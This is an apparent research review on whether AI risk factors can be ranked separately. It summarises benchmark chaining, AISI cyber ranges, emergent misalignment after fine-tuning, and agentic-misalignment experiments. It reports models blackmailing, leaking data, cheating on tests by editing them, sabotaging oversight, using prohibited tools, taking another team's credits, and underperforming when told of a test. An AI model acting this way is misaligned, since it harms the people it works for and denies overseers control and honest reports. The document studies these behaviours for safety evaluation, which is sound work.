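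On two software benchmarks, agents did much worse when tasks came in sequence. ChainSWE, by Jin and colleagues, contains 304 programming problems arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the failures later in a chain were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a correct start. In SWE-Milestone, by Deng and colleagues, agents scored roughly 80% or more on separate milestones, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. Both benchmarks compare two ways of testing, and nobody had multiplied the separate scores to see what the independent-steps model would predict.

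Agents can also fail a long task by giving up, which a list of technical skills would not cover. *SkillHorizon* (2026) builds long tasks by combining skills. From its smallest workload to its largest, the average share of goals that agents completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%, and agents increasingly stopped with much of the work undone and plenty of tool calls left.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), the product model instead underestimated success. The paper tested 19 models on office-style jobs that an agent carries out by sending requests to other software. On average, models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20, or 61% of chains when those that no model passed are included. Success on the chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtask success rates.

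This is partly because the chains did not need every subtask. The graders checked only the final result and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs typically made 14 requests for 20 nominal subtasks, so the agents had found shorter routes. Multiplying all 20 rates therefore counted possible failures on steps the agents could skip.

Averaging can also create such a gap. If one model passes 99% of subtasks and another passes 87%, their average is 93%, which predicts a 23% success rate on chains of 20 subtasks (0.93²⁰). But the models would complete 82% and 6% of the chains, an average of 44%. Peng and colleagues therefore advise multiplying within each task before averaging across tasks. Multiplying within each model before averaging across models avoids the same error.

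The failures in *APIFlow-Bench* also complicate any ranking of skills. The benchmark scores seven capabilities, such as logging in and recovering from errors. Excluding the chains that no model passed, 77% of failing runs did the work correctly and went wrong only in reporting the answer, which is not one of the seven capabilities.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that models must recognise that a task combines basic skills and match each skill to the right step. This suggests another ability that a list of component skills may omit, so an agent could score well on every listed skill and still lack it.

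### Retries and alternative routes

A weak skill matters much less if the agent can try again. With r independent attempts and a reliable way to tell when one has worked, a success rate of p becomes

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

In the earlier example, allowing five attempts at debugging raises its success rate from 0.3 to 0.83 and the chance of completing the whole task from 0.216 to 0.60. Adding 0.1 to the success rate for writing the program would then raise the overall chance by 0.075, compared with 0.067 for finding information and 0.065 for a single debugging attempt. Debugging has gone from the most important skill to the least important, although the agent's success rate per attempt hasn't changed.

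How much retries help depends on why the agent fails. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that many failures would recur on a retry. In *APIFlow-Bench*, by contrast, the models differed by 7 percentage points in how often at least one of five attempts succeeded, but by 44 points in how often all five did. A panel concerned about an attacker who can try many times should therefore rank skills differently from one concerned about an agent with a single chance.

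Having a second way to complete a step has much the same effect as a retry. If an agent can complete a step in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds 75% of the time. Improving one way from 50% to 60% then adds 5 percentage points, instead of the 10 it would add if it were the only way. Neither way is a bottleneck, and each becomes less valuable as the other improves.

### Simulated cyberattacks

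The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models both on narrow cybersecurity tasks and on "ranges", simulated computer networks in which an attack takes many steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt. The model completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well on the longest narrow tasks and completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

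These figures don't contradict the independent-steps model, even though performance was good on the narrow tasks and poor on the ranges. A success rate of 98.4% on each of 32 steps would give 60% overall, and 96.3% would give 30%. Six narrow tasks are far too few to distinguish those per-step rates from 100%, and the ranges may require skills that the narrow tasks don't cover. AISI also allowed up to 40 times as much text per attempt on the ranges as on the narrow tasks.

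AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a more direct comparison. The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model could stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The number of steps completed therefore shows where a model stopped, but not which skill it needed. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because they come from few ranges.

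The newest result suggests that a fixed list of steps may become a poor guide. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successful models found routes that AISI had not intended. If a panel had ranked skills by their place in a planned route, an agent could have avoided the supposed bottleneck.

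### When a bottleneck ranking is sound

Ranking skills by bottleneck works best when a task requires every skill and one is far weaker than the rest. The whole task can't succeed more often than any step it requires, whether or not the steps are independent. If an agent passes a required step in only 2% of attempts at the full task, its overall success rate is at most 2%, however good its other skills are. The 2% must include any retries and be measured under the conditions of the full task, because a score from an easier, separate test doesn't set this limit.

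The order of the remaining skills is less certain. When their rates are similar, workload and earlier errors can easily change the rates by more than the gaps between them. In the programming example, if the rate for finding information fell from 0.9 to 0.75, about the loss Zhao measured on shared steps, that skill would rank below writing the program.

Evaluators can test a suspected bottleneck directly by supplying the correct result for one step and letting the agent do the rest. If the steps in the original example were independent, supplying a debugged program would raise the agent's success from 22% to 72%, while supplying the information it had to find would raise it only to 24%. The test also works when the steps are not independent, because the agent still does all the other steps in the full task. However, it does not separate the benefit of removing the risk of failure at that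 step from the benefit of giving the agent a cleaner starting point for the next.

This is also a realistic test for many misuse scenarios, because a person or a specialised program could supply the missing step. Then a skill that is a bottleneck for an unaided agent may hardly matter, and the panel would have to rank the other skills again.

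## How training one tendency changes others

Ten of the 37 entries on the European Union's list are propensities. A panel could rank them one by one if developers could change each without changing the others. Researchers have tested whether this is possible more directly for propensities than for capabilities, by training a model to have one bad tendency and then checking for others.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

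Betley and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

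The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

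Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. Secure code did not produce the effect, and the same insecure code mostly did not produce it either when the user asked for it as material for a security course. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the spread. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote the code. If so, "writes insecure code" is a poor entry for a ranking, because models that share this habit can differ greatly in their other behaviour.

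The teaching comparison needs more replication. Nadaf repeated it on a model with 14 billion parameters and collected 400 answers from each training run. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of answers were harmful after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, so the expected difference was missing and possibly reversed. A more sensitive measurement, of how the first training step shifted the probabilities of harmful answers, showed a small difference in the expected direction. Nadaf worked alone with one model in which misalignment was weak, so these results call for caution about the comparison but don't refute it.

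The main effect is much better established. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the model already contained some representation of general misbehaviour that the training could strengthen.

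### When a model learns to cheat

Many developers have accidentally trained models that cheat, though few would deliberately train one on bad advice. A model that cheats by exploiting a flaw in the grader, for instance by editing the tests its program has to pass, is reward hacking. Domingues and colleagues list a November 2025 study by Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues among the demonstrations of emergent misalignment, because it produced the effect through reward hacking in production reinforcement learning.

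Wang and colleagues found a more limited spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. They also studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time because its grader did not detect the cheating. They compared it with a copy trained with a stricter grader, which almost never cheated. Both cheating models scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment, which looks for malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Yet both had become more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools they did not have, and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. Only GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

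The wider tests showed that cheating came with deception and sabotage of oversight, which are much closer to cheating than advice to rob a bank is. A panel that used only the main test would have concluded that cheating was a separate phenomenon.

The effect also depended on the starting model. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already misbehaved in a few narrow areas. Training it on examples of cheating made that misbehaviour more frequent but did not spread it to new areas, whereas training it on bad advice caused widespread misbehaviour.

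### Persona directions

The most developed explanation is that several tendencies share a cause inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A trait can correspond to a direction, a particular pattern of change in those numbers, and researchers can steer the model by moving its activations along that direction:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the original list of activations, v is the direction, and α sets how far to move along v. A negative α moves the model away from the trait.

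In Anthropic's version of this work, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such directions persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each vector is the difference between the average activations for text that shows a trait and for text that doesn't, and that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait to start. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moved models along these directions broadly enough to account for emergent misalignment.

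Wang and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features. They started with 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, and steered the model with each. Ten controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models improved their answers.

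A model first learns from an enormous body of text that contains many kinds of character. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character than from a good one. According to one explanation, training on bad advice therefore strengthens the bad character, including its other habits.

The steering results are good evidence of a shared cause, since the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the direction, but they don't show that it is the only cause. Steering towards the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering towards sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different training sets also produced different patterns of misbehaviour, none of which matched any one direction. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, and models trained on bad advice gave users more harmful recommendations.

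*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises such explanations for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It favours an explanation based on how models ordinarily generalise from training data. On that view, the tendencies still share a cause, but a panel would look for it in the training data.

### Can the narrow habit exist without the broad one?

If one cause produces both a trained habit and other changes in behaviour, it may be hard to train the habit without the other changes. Nadaf extracted a few persona directions from a model before any harmful training, then removed them from its activations throughout the fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing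 them also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit, so the experiment did not produce the habit without the misaligned answers.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example.

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 good examples. Its misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The general misbehaviour can therefore be mostly removed while some of the habit of writing insecure code remains, so the two are at least partly separable in that direction, although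 nobody has shown an easy way to install the habit alone.

### How many kinds of misbehaviour there are

Domingues and colleagues measured the spread across eight kinds of misbehaviour: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets, which gave 104 models to test, and left out any question on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated

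Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. Dividing by 1 − r allows for behaviours that were already common and had less room to increase. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The average was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after harmless training, which in nearly all cases used the same prompts with good answers.

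The eight behaviours mostly rose together. A single component, a weighted combination of all eight, accounted for 77.5% of the variance. The second component, mainly deception, accounted for 9.8%, and the third, mainly help with weapons, accounted for 4.1%. The researchers also calculated the effective number of dimensions, which equals 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares. Eight equal components would give 8, and these data gave 1.63.

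That low number reflects the models more than the behaviours. Before calculating it, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average result for each dataset, which left mainly the very large differences between models. Averaged over the datasets, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Much of the shared component may therefore measure how easily a model changes under this kind of training, just as much of Zhu's general factor measured how recent a model was.

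Which behaviours changed depended more on the details. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight original questions from Betley and colleagues. In 68% of the pairs, Δ for at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and deception was most often the behaviour that differed most. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the original questions across these eight models, but it still raised discrimination by 0.18, an increase that the overall score alone would not reveal.

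### What safety benchmarks have in common

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared dimensions among safety tests already in use. The team, which included AISI researchers, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions.

The educational-testing formula used earlier comes from item response theory, which explains each answer by the test-taker's level on a hidden trait, the question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates high levels from low ones. Analysts estimate all three together from many test-takers' answers, so they can compare AI models on one scale even if the models answered different questions.

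The team estimated each model's level on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, compared with 75% in the capability data of Haznitrama and colleagues. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. They preferred three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but could not clearly rule out a two-factor model.

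| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Factor | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Fine-tuned language model |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Language model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed | Language model |
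| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness | Classifier |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Truthfulness | Automatic text-comparison score |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Contextual harm | Matching of set phrases |

Some of the benchmarks largely duplicate one another. Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, because models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, a model can raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind.

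Questions within benchmarks also overlapped. Three short tests with 75 questions in total, less than 2% of the full set, ranked new models on the three factors in nearly the same order as the full set did. The correlations were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Randomly chosen questions did nearly as well for refusal strictness and contextual harm when the tests were the same size, so much of the reduction was possible because the questions were redundant, rather than because they were carefully selected.

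The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to how they grouped into factors. Five of the eight are meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but those five were spread across all three factors. The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method, because its two benchmarks are the only ones scored by matching set phrases. The study compares finished models, so, like the work on capabilities, it can't show whether a developer could change one tendency without changing others.

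### Good behaviour that spreads, and good behaviour that doesn't

If bad habits can spread from narrow training, good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training set sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

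| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the bad action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss ethics and values | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows show similar results, but the two models behaved differently on separate, broader audits. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits. The model trained to advise users did best, even though its examples were less like the test because they showed a person in difficulty rather than an AI. The reasoning in the examples mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's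 statement of how Claude should behave and why), misbehaviour in the dilemmas rose to 19%.

The same tendency can therefore look independent of others or linked to them, depending on how developers train it. A panel would conclude that blackmail can change by itself if it saw only the results of training on similar dilemmas, but would group it with many other tendencies if it saw only the results of training on advice.

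As in the comparison with security courses, framing during training had an effect. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to stop at nothing before examples of good behaviour. This instruction alone makes models behave worse, but the good examples reduced misbehaviour more when the instruction came before them.

Wide improvement seems to be the exception. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Findings on training with documents also conflict. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and in their experiments such gains survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's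 *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AI tended to vanish after it learned to reason, and that neither good nor bad documents made much difference in realistic tests. The two companies used different models and documents, so each result could hold for the setup that produced it.

The effect of one stage of training can also depend on an earlier stage. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. A study that varied only the fine-tuning would have missed this interaction.

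### Tendencies, clusters or causes

A ranking used to decide what to test first is better if it lists clusters of tendencies rather than single ones. One good test of refusal can replace several, and a rise in one kind of misbehaviour after new training is a reason to check the others. Deception and help with weapons should still be listed separately, because they followed the general trend least closely in the fine-tuning experiments.

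Once a panel has chosen a scenario, it has to go back to considering tendencies one at a time. Flattering users won't cause an agent to copy itself to an outside server, even if the same training made both behaviours more likely. An average across a cluster of tendencies could hide the one that the accident depends on.

Shared causes belong in a separate table for developers who are deciding what to change in training. Reward hacking would rank high there because it can increase both deception and sabotage of oversight. Listing it in the same table as those effects would count them twice. Persona directions are less suitable as rows because several overlap, but they may give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona direction became more active with only 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

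When two tendencies share a cause, scoring them separately can also underestimate the risk that they occur together. Suppose that an accident requires an agent both to deceive its supervisors and to disable a monitor, and that half of all models do each with probability 2% while the other half do each with probability 20%. Each tendency averages 11%, so a panel that multiplied the averages would estimate the chance of both at 1.2%. If the two acts are independent within each model, the true average is 2.0%. Doubling either tendency doubles the risk, but a change in training that doubles both quadruples it, and a ranking that considers one tendency at a time would not include that change.

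## How harmful behaviour depends on the prompt and the situation

A panel could rank a propensity without naming the situation only if the rate of the behaviour was similar across situations, or if the order of models and causes at least stayed the same. Researchers have tested this by placing the same models in many simulated workplaces and changing one feature at a time.

### Threats and conflicting goals

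Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2025, under the name "agentic misalignment". A model worked as an email agent in a simulated company. The experiments independently varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the company's goals conflicted with the model's. Some models used blackmail or leaked confidential information.

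Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI extended this design in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They varied threat and goal conflict independently of each other and of ten other features, such as instructions to act independently and the date in the scenario. They ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 scenarios, three adapted from Lynch and colleagues. They counted "unsanctioned" acts, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting down the AI. Many of these acts were much milder than blackmail.

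To estimate the effect of each feature, they fitted the formula

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of an unsanctioned act, F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, and b is a starting level for each pair of model and scenario. Each feature multiplies the odds of the act, P / (1 − P), by a fixed amount.

Suppose that a threat and a goal conflict each double the odds that a model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs with neither would do so in about 2% with one and 4% with both. A model that misbehaves in 50% of runs with neither would do so in about 67% with one and 80% with both. As in the invented harm example, the effects add up only on the logarithmic scale. The threat alone adds about 1 percentage point for the first model and 17 for the second. If the goal conflict is already present, the threat adds only 13 for the second model.

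Across all the models, goal conflict had a larger and more consistent effect than threat. Where goal conflicts and stated goals clearly affected a model in a scenario, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases, while threats increased it less consistently.

Goal conflict's lead depends partly on one scenario, in which a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking first counted as unsanctioned, although it may have been sensible. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this scenario and three others with similarly debatable behaviour, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. The order of the two causes may therefore depend on which scenarios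 are included.

Adding irrelevant material, such as more emails to sort, made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's models misbehave less. It had almost no effect on Google's models.

The formula has no terms for interactions between features. The researchers tested for a few interactions, found none that were significant, and expected most to be small. But they ran some set-ups 30 times each to find out how much of the behaviour anyone could predict from the features. On average, a version of the formula with extra details about each scenario captured about half of the predictable part. Interactions and details that the formula left out may each account for some of the rest.

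### The same model in different scenarios

The starting levels varied widely. The table gives the share of runs with an unsanctioned act for six of the models in three of the scenarios.

| Model | Company email agent (alert version) | Email opposing a chip purchase | Flagging a wrong decision in a security review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 30% |
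| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 53% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 4% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2% | 21% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks the most dangerous of the six models in the first scenario and the second safest in the third. Claude 3.5 Haiku rises from 14% to 99%. Rescaling the scores could not remove these reversals.

Järviniemi and colleagues published such rates for all 253 pairs of model and scenario, so the variance can be split as in the reactor studies. With each pair weighted equally, differences between models account for about 14% of the variance in the rates, differences between scenarios for 31%, and particular combinations of model and scenario for 54%. Chance explains little of the variance, because every rate comes from more than 100 runs and most come from over a thousand.

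In two of the scenarios, some models may have misbehaved because they misunderstood the task. Without those two, the shares are 32% for the model, 22% for the scenario and 45% for the combination. The combination has the largest share with or without them, but whether the model or the scenario matters more depends on which scenarios are included. These figures are in percentage points and would differ on the logarithmic scale. The researchers had also adjusted the scenarios until some models misbehaved, so the scenarios are not a sample of ordinary work.

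### Pressure, wording and blocked routes

Several studies have tried to find out which parts of a situation affect harmful behaviour. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models two tools for the same task, one safe and one that the instructions clearly prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error. Up to twelve messages then put the model under increasing pressure of one kind, such as a deadline, financial losses or a threat to the model itself. By the highest level of pressure, models had used the prohibited tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. Without pressure, most models had low rates, including about 2% for OpenAI's o3, but the small model Qwen 3 8B used the prohibited tool in 58% of scenarios.

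Pressure may not explain the whole increase. A run counted as harmful if the model used the prohibited tool at any point, and a run through all the levels could last up to 156 turns, compared with 12 at the first level. Runs under pressure therefore gave models more opportunities to use the prohibited tool and included more failures of the safe one.

The prohibited tool's name had a large effect on how often some models used it. For example, o4-mini used the tool in 15.8% of scenarios when the name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same.

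A later experiment separated the effect of pressure from the effect of the safe tool failing. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, tested seven open models in three scenarios where the safe tool either recovered after a wait or failed permanently. Permanent failure increased use of the risky tool in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and scenario and reduced it in none. With the safe tool permanently broken, adding a passage that applied one of eight kinds of pressure increased use of the risky tool in 28 of 168 comparisons, reduced it in 43 and made no difference in 97. Each of these comparisons had at most six runs per side, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

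Qi and colleagues also asked models to complete records from given facts. Adding a sentence that stated a preference for a favourable outcome raised the share of false or incomplete records from 37.5% to 45.3% for medical claims, but lowered it from 88.7% to 81.5% for album sales. Averaging the two results could make the sentence seem to have almost no effect.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a similar contrast between the effects of blocked routes and high stakes. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was normally against the rules. In one task, a team had run short of money for cloud services, and the agent could take credits from another team without approval. The table shows how much each change to the task affected how often models took the shortcut.

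| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 |
| Describing success as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential stakes to that description | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. The study changed one feature at a time from a fixed starting point, so it can't show whether higher stakes would matter once the procedure is blocked.

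The effect of an instruction may depend heavily on the set-up in which it is given. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put agents in dilemmas between finishing a task and respecting ethical limits. Telling one model to reason as a utilitarian, by aiming for the greatest overall benefit, raised its rate of harmful choices by 28.4 points in one set-up and lowered it by 22.9 in another. Some unrecorded difference may be partly responsible, because a condition with the same description gave a rate of 64% in one set of runs and about 80% in the other.

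### Contrived scenarios and missing exits

Critics object that such experiments reveal more about the researchers' ingenuity than about models. UK AISI notes that researchers find the behaviour by searching for it, so it is unclear how often it occurs in ordinary use. It also notes that much of the behaviour could have an innocent explanation. For example, a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict.

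The search can also distort estimates of what causes the behaviour. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers selected a version that happened to work with the threat in place. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried each rewrite on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. They acknowledge that this makes comparisons between features fairer but doesn't make the scenarios more realistic.

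Another common objection is that a model with no acceptable way to finish its task has been pushed into misbehaving. *Instrumental Choices* partly answers this, because seven of its eight versions left the official procedure available, and models still took the shortcut in a small share of those runs. Across all eight versions, they took it in 5.1% of runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than any model in the AISI study, never took it in 168 runs each, though their true rates could still be nearly 2%.

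The same study also supports the objection, since blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In a follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the blocked version of three tasks with the Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. Simply reminding them of the policy had the same effect.

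If a test gives an agent no approved way to stop, the result is specific to deployments with the same constraint. It is still relevant, because agents sometimes get stuck in real work too. Even under this constraint, models behave differently. In the cloud-services task, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

### When a model suspects a test

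Lynch and colleagues also reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was a test. This does not prove that suspecting a test prevented blackmail, because the researchers did not control what the model believed. The same reasoning might lead a model both to notice that a scenario looks artificial and to reject blackmail. A model that has decided against blackmail may also be more likely to comment on how odd the choice is.

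Telling a model that it is being tested gives a cleaner comparison. When Qi and colleagues did this, the average rate of false or incomplete records fell from 32.4% to 25.4%, but nearly all the decreases were inconsistent between repetitions. The notice also made six of the seven models slightly less accurate on questions about hazardous subjects, compared with harmless ones. A lower score on the hazardous questions is a sign of deliberate underperformance, which the researchers were looking for, though it could be mistaken for caution. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from suspecting one.

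Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying that they suspected a test had little causal effect on how models behaved on benchmarks, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. It also describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, although the models never mentioned a test.

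Models' suspicion that they are being tested also varies with the situation. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 69% of runs as the company email agent but in 6% of runs about the chip purchase. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflict, which made misbehaviour more likely, also made the Claude 4.5 models more suspicious. The measured effect of goal conflict on behaviour may therefore be partly direct and partly due to suspicion, and they could not separate the two with their data.

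### Traits, situations and if-then profiles

Psychologists have long argued over whether people have stable traits. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that a person's behaviour in one situation is a weak guide to their behaviour in another. Defenders of traits replied that a person's average behaviour over many situations is fairly stable. The two claims are compatible, and in 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that each person also has a stable pattern of responses to particular situations. One child may become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, while another does the reverse. The two children could be equally aggressive on average but need different help.

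*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is a person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. If everyone responded to situations in the same way, people would keep their order in every situation and a ranking by τ would hold everywhere. An if-then profile requires responses that differ between people, and the paper adds a term for this. It cites a study of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variance in 26 traits was within persons rather than between them. That figure includes noise and responses that everyone shares, so individual profiles can explain only part of it.

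For AI models, the 54% share for combinations of model and scenario measures these individual responses more directly. In the cybersecurity scenario of the broken-tool experiment, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when the normal one was due to recover. When the normal tool failed permanently, the model used the risky one in 42 of 102 runs, each time after seeing the failure. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.5 Pro often used the risky tool without trying the normal one. A more reliable normal tool would probably make DeepSeek's model much safer in that scenario but have little effect on the other three.

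A panel could enter such profiles in its table instead of a single propensity score, ranking "uses a prohibited tool after the approved one fails" separately from "uses a prohibited tool when the approved one works". It could not measure a complete profile, because the twelve features in the AISI study have about 7.4 million possible combinations in a scenario that includes them all, and some small wording changes had large effects. The panel would have to choose a few situations that are likely in its deployment. The results on blocked procedures suggest testing what an agent does when it can't finish its task by approved means before testing how it responds to urgent language.

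## How scaffolds and tools change measured capability

A panel could rank an affordance separately if that affordance improved every model by about the same amount. Evaluators can check this by running several models in several scaffolds (which many recent papers call harnesses), since each scaffold provides a different set of affordances.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

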